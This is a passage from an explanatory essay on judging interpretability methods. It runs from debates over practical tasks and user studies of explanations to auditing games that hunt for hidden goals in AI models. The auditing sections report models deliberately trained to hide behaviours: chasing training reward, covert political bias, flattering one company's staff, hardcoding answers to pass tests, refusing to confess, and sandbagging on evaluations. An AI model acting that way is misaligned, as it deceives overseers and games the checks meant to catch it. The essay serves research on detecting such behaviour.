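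To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to regularly try to break their own tests, run them on different kinds of data, and replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the goal concerns future models, because nobody can yet check whether a lie detector works on a model that doesn't exist. A lender, by contrast, can wait a year and count how many applicants win approval.

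Nanda and colleagues also give more weight to a success that the researcher wasn't aiming for. For example, many directions in a model's activity will interfere with its tendency to say "I don't know", so finding one by searching for that effect proves little. They were more impressed by a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because it was found without searching for that effect. A lender could use the same idea by choosing an explanation method for one purpose and then checking whether it also helps with another.

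### Understanding for its own sake

In a comment on Nanda and colleagues' post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and they might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Ngo also worries that work on a task such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested could drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

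Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work. The examples of Newton and Darwin are also selective, since we rarely remember the people whose curiosity led nowhere. But Ngo's objection doesn't require that curiosity usually succeeds. If a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, a field that funds only projects with a clear task could miss them. Nanda and colleagues accept that complete reverse-engineering might eventually work and don't want everyone to stop trying.

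Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from the outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working than people who know only that it passes today's tasks.

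Gao agrees that researchers need measurable progress, but would measure understanding directly. In one test, someone explains when a part of the network becomes active. Researchers then replace that part's real activity with the activity the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. In another, they disable everything except a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces a certain behaviour, and check whether the behaviour survives.

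There has been progress by this standard. The explanation of one simple behaviour in a well-known 2022 paper required more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models they trained from scratch to be easier to understand.

These tests are a kind of faithfulness test, so they may have the weaknesses of removal tests. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in the weaker tests' scores as they improve their methods, and to replace the scores when they do. Nanda and colleagues recommend something similar for tasks. The two sides disagree more about whether a partial understanding of a network is worth having before anyone can use it than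 about Goodhart's law.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible. To be certain of even one answer about a network, the commenter argues, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that might make the answer wrong, and no human could track that much detail. Another commenter defends Gao by arguing that if developers correct a model using a signal of bad behaviour from a simpler method, they may train it to behave badly without producing the signal. A deeper understanding might show them the cause of the behaviour, which they could then fix directly.

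*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that Nanda and colleagues' approach puts researchers at a disadvantage, because they do the extra work of studying a network's internals and then have to compete with methods that don't require it. Only work that wins the comparison survives, whether or not it taught anyone how the network functions. A lender should have no objection, since it has no reason to pay for a complicated tool that does worse than a simple one. The problem is more serious for a research field, where a method that loses on this year's models might be the only one that works on later ones.

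Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, supports testing on practical tasks but thinks researchers have often chosen the wrong ones. Marks argued that DeepMind's experiment with harmful requests tested whether a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find a model's concepts.

Marks prefers to look for problems where no data can separate bad behaviour from good. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. If the people checking its answers share its beliefs, they will see the same answers either way. Someone who could examine the model's reasoning might be able to tell the difference.

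But Marks's own experience shows how hard such tasks are to find. Marks and colleagues used SAE units to remove gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Comparisons with simple methods like this one led Marks to conclude that the original success was less impressive than it seemed, and that problems that require interpretability are rarer than people thought.

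### Predicting an AI's answer and making a decision

Two tasks that look almost the same can favour different explanations. Buçinca and colleagues showed people 24 pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. In one experiment, 183 participants learned the true fat content and predicted what an AI system would answer. In the other, 102 participants answered the question themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

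Both experiments used two kinds of explanation. One kind showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI was simulated and made mistakes on a quarter of the meals. In an example from Buçinca and colleagues, the AI listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

They later asked 11 people to make the decisions while saying their thoughts aloud. The table compares the results.

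| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding for oneself | Deciding while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | similar plates | ingredients | similar plates |
| Explanation most people trusted more | similar plates | ingredients | similar plates |
| Overall accuracy | no clear difference | no clear difference | – |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | no clear difference | better with similar plates | – |

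If a company had tested the explanations by asking people to predict the AI's answers, it would have learned that they preferred explanations showing similar plates, and then found that its users preferred lists of ingredients. If it had instead asked its users which explanation they preferred, it would have chosen the lists of ingredients, which made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to effort. People who have to predict an AI's answer must study its explanation, and they like the one that is easier to follow. But people making their own decision can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. The lists took more thought, so people may have trusted the AI instead of studying them. Thinking aloud seems to have made people pay attention, which would explain why their preferences matched those in the prediction task.

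The evidence against prediction tasks is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Neither task showed a difference in overall accuracy between the two explanations, but their results differed for the cases in which the AI was wrong, which matter most to a credit officer deciding whether to overrule a model. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so these are unlikely to be due to chance.

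Unlike the fraud analysts, people in this study made better decisions with explanations than with recommendations alone. The explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, which people could check against the photograph. But the crowd workers judging photographs with a simulated AI had little at stake, so even the "actual" task was only a stand-in for a decision with consequences.

### From technical objectives to simulated users

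Defining the real use more narrowly can make a task a better proxy. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes technical objectives from use cases. A technical objective is something a method can optimise directly, such as finding the smallest change to an input that reverses the prediction. A use case is a practical problem that someone wants to solve. The paper compares explanation methods to medical tests. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither shows whether the patient is healthy.

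"Debugging" is too broad to count as a use case, because a method may reveal one kind of bug and miss another. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a data scientist worries that a model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. The use case is then to find out whether a model relies on one object to detect another that often appears with it. They treat the opposite problem, in which a model relies on an object's absence, as a separate use case, because a method that works for one may not work for the other.

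They suggest testing methods with simulated users before recruiting real ones. For the tennis racket, the simulation would work as follows:

1. The researcher creates some sets of photographs in which people and rackets usually appear together, and others in which they don't.
2. The researcher trains models on these sets and checks, with photographs that separate the two objects, which models rely on the person.
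3. The explanation method explains each model's predictions.
4. A simple rule stands in for the user by measuring how much of each explanation falls on the person.
5. The researcher checks whether this measure is higher for the models that really do rely on the person.

Suppose a method places an average of 40% of its attribution on the person when the model is faulty and 38% when it is sound. A user who looked only at a faulty model would see the person highlighted and think the method had worked. The simulation would show that the method highlights the person about as much whether or not the model is faulty.

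A method that passes should then go to data scientists, who try to identify the faulty models themselves. Chen and colleagues also recommend checking whether the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the most successful.

The simulations described earlier, which Chen and other colleagues published in 2022, use a trained algorithm instead of this fixed rule, so the test depends less on one person's guess about how users read an explanation. People did better with the explanations that scored higher in those simulations.

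This agreement is most likely when people fail because the explanation lacks the information they need, and less likely when the explanation contains it but people overlook it or don't act on it. A trained algorithm doesn't get bored, or trust an AI to save effort as Buçinca and colleagues' participants may have done.

### Looking for a hidden goal

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their model's hidden goal was to pursue high scores from its training process in ways its developers didn't intend, and three of four teams discovered it. Nanda and colleagues praise the game as a task truly about understanding a model.

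They also call it "far from a perfect proxy". Auditors received a dataset that included some of the documents used to give the model its goal, and these were obviously suspicious once found. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search through the data. Marks agrees that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, was a good method to compare against.

SAEs did help people extract the hidden goal, which would look like strong evidence for using them if the comparison were left out. But the full result mostly shows that auditors should search the training data when they have it. It is weaker evidence about how to audit a model whose fault doesn't come from a few revealing documents, or one whose developer won't share the data.

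Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because people can't look for the same secret twice. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

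They taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which gave 56 models in all.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The auditor made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

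Three of the tools let the agent prompt the model to continue a text outside the usual chat format, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the agent had chosen. In another version of each tool, a helper model wrote many different prompts and gave the agent all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three prompting tools, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
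| Continuing a text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have continued a text, it never tried. When the agent worked alone, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the helper version reliably exposed with the same underlying technique.

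Some tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these attempts it used its questions on Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

In other cases the agent had the right evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. An SAE correctly identified units related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and it missed the cheating.

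Hullman and colleagues' distinction between theoretic and behavioural value helps explain the gap. A test of the tool alone measures whether its output contains useful evidence, but the agent's success depends on what it does with that evidence. Improving the SAE's output for the cheating model might have added useful evidence without making the agent any more successful.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. With chat alone, the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because it got ideas for questions from units related to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the prompting tools with a helper succeeded in 15. Asking a model to write the user's message worked especially well for the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. That model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic,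 which gave the agent an obvious question to pursue.

AuditBench's task also differs from real auditing. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the score didn't penalise the agent's nine wrong guesses. A real auditor would have to decide which of the ten guesses was right, and whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all. The best tool for a small AI agent may also not be the best one for a person, or for a more capable agent that doesn't need a helper to write its prompts.

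The results also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. For models trained on documents, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time when it had a helper and could make the model continue a text. This may be partly because continuing a text resembles training on ordinary documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the agent did worse with 9 of 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

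Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. The kind of secret may matter as much as the training. Prompting worked best in AuditBench, but in an earlier game they cite, auditors who could study only the models' outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately doing badly on tests.
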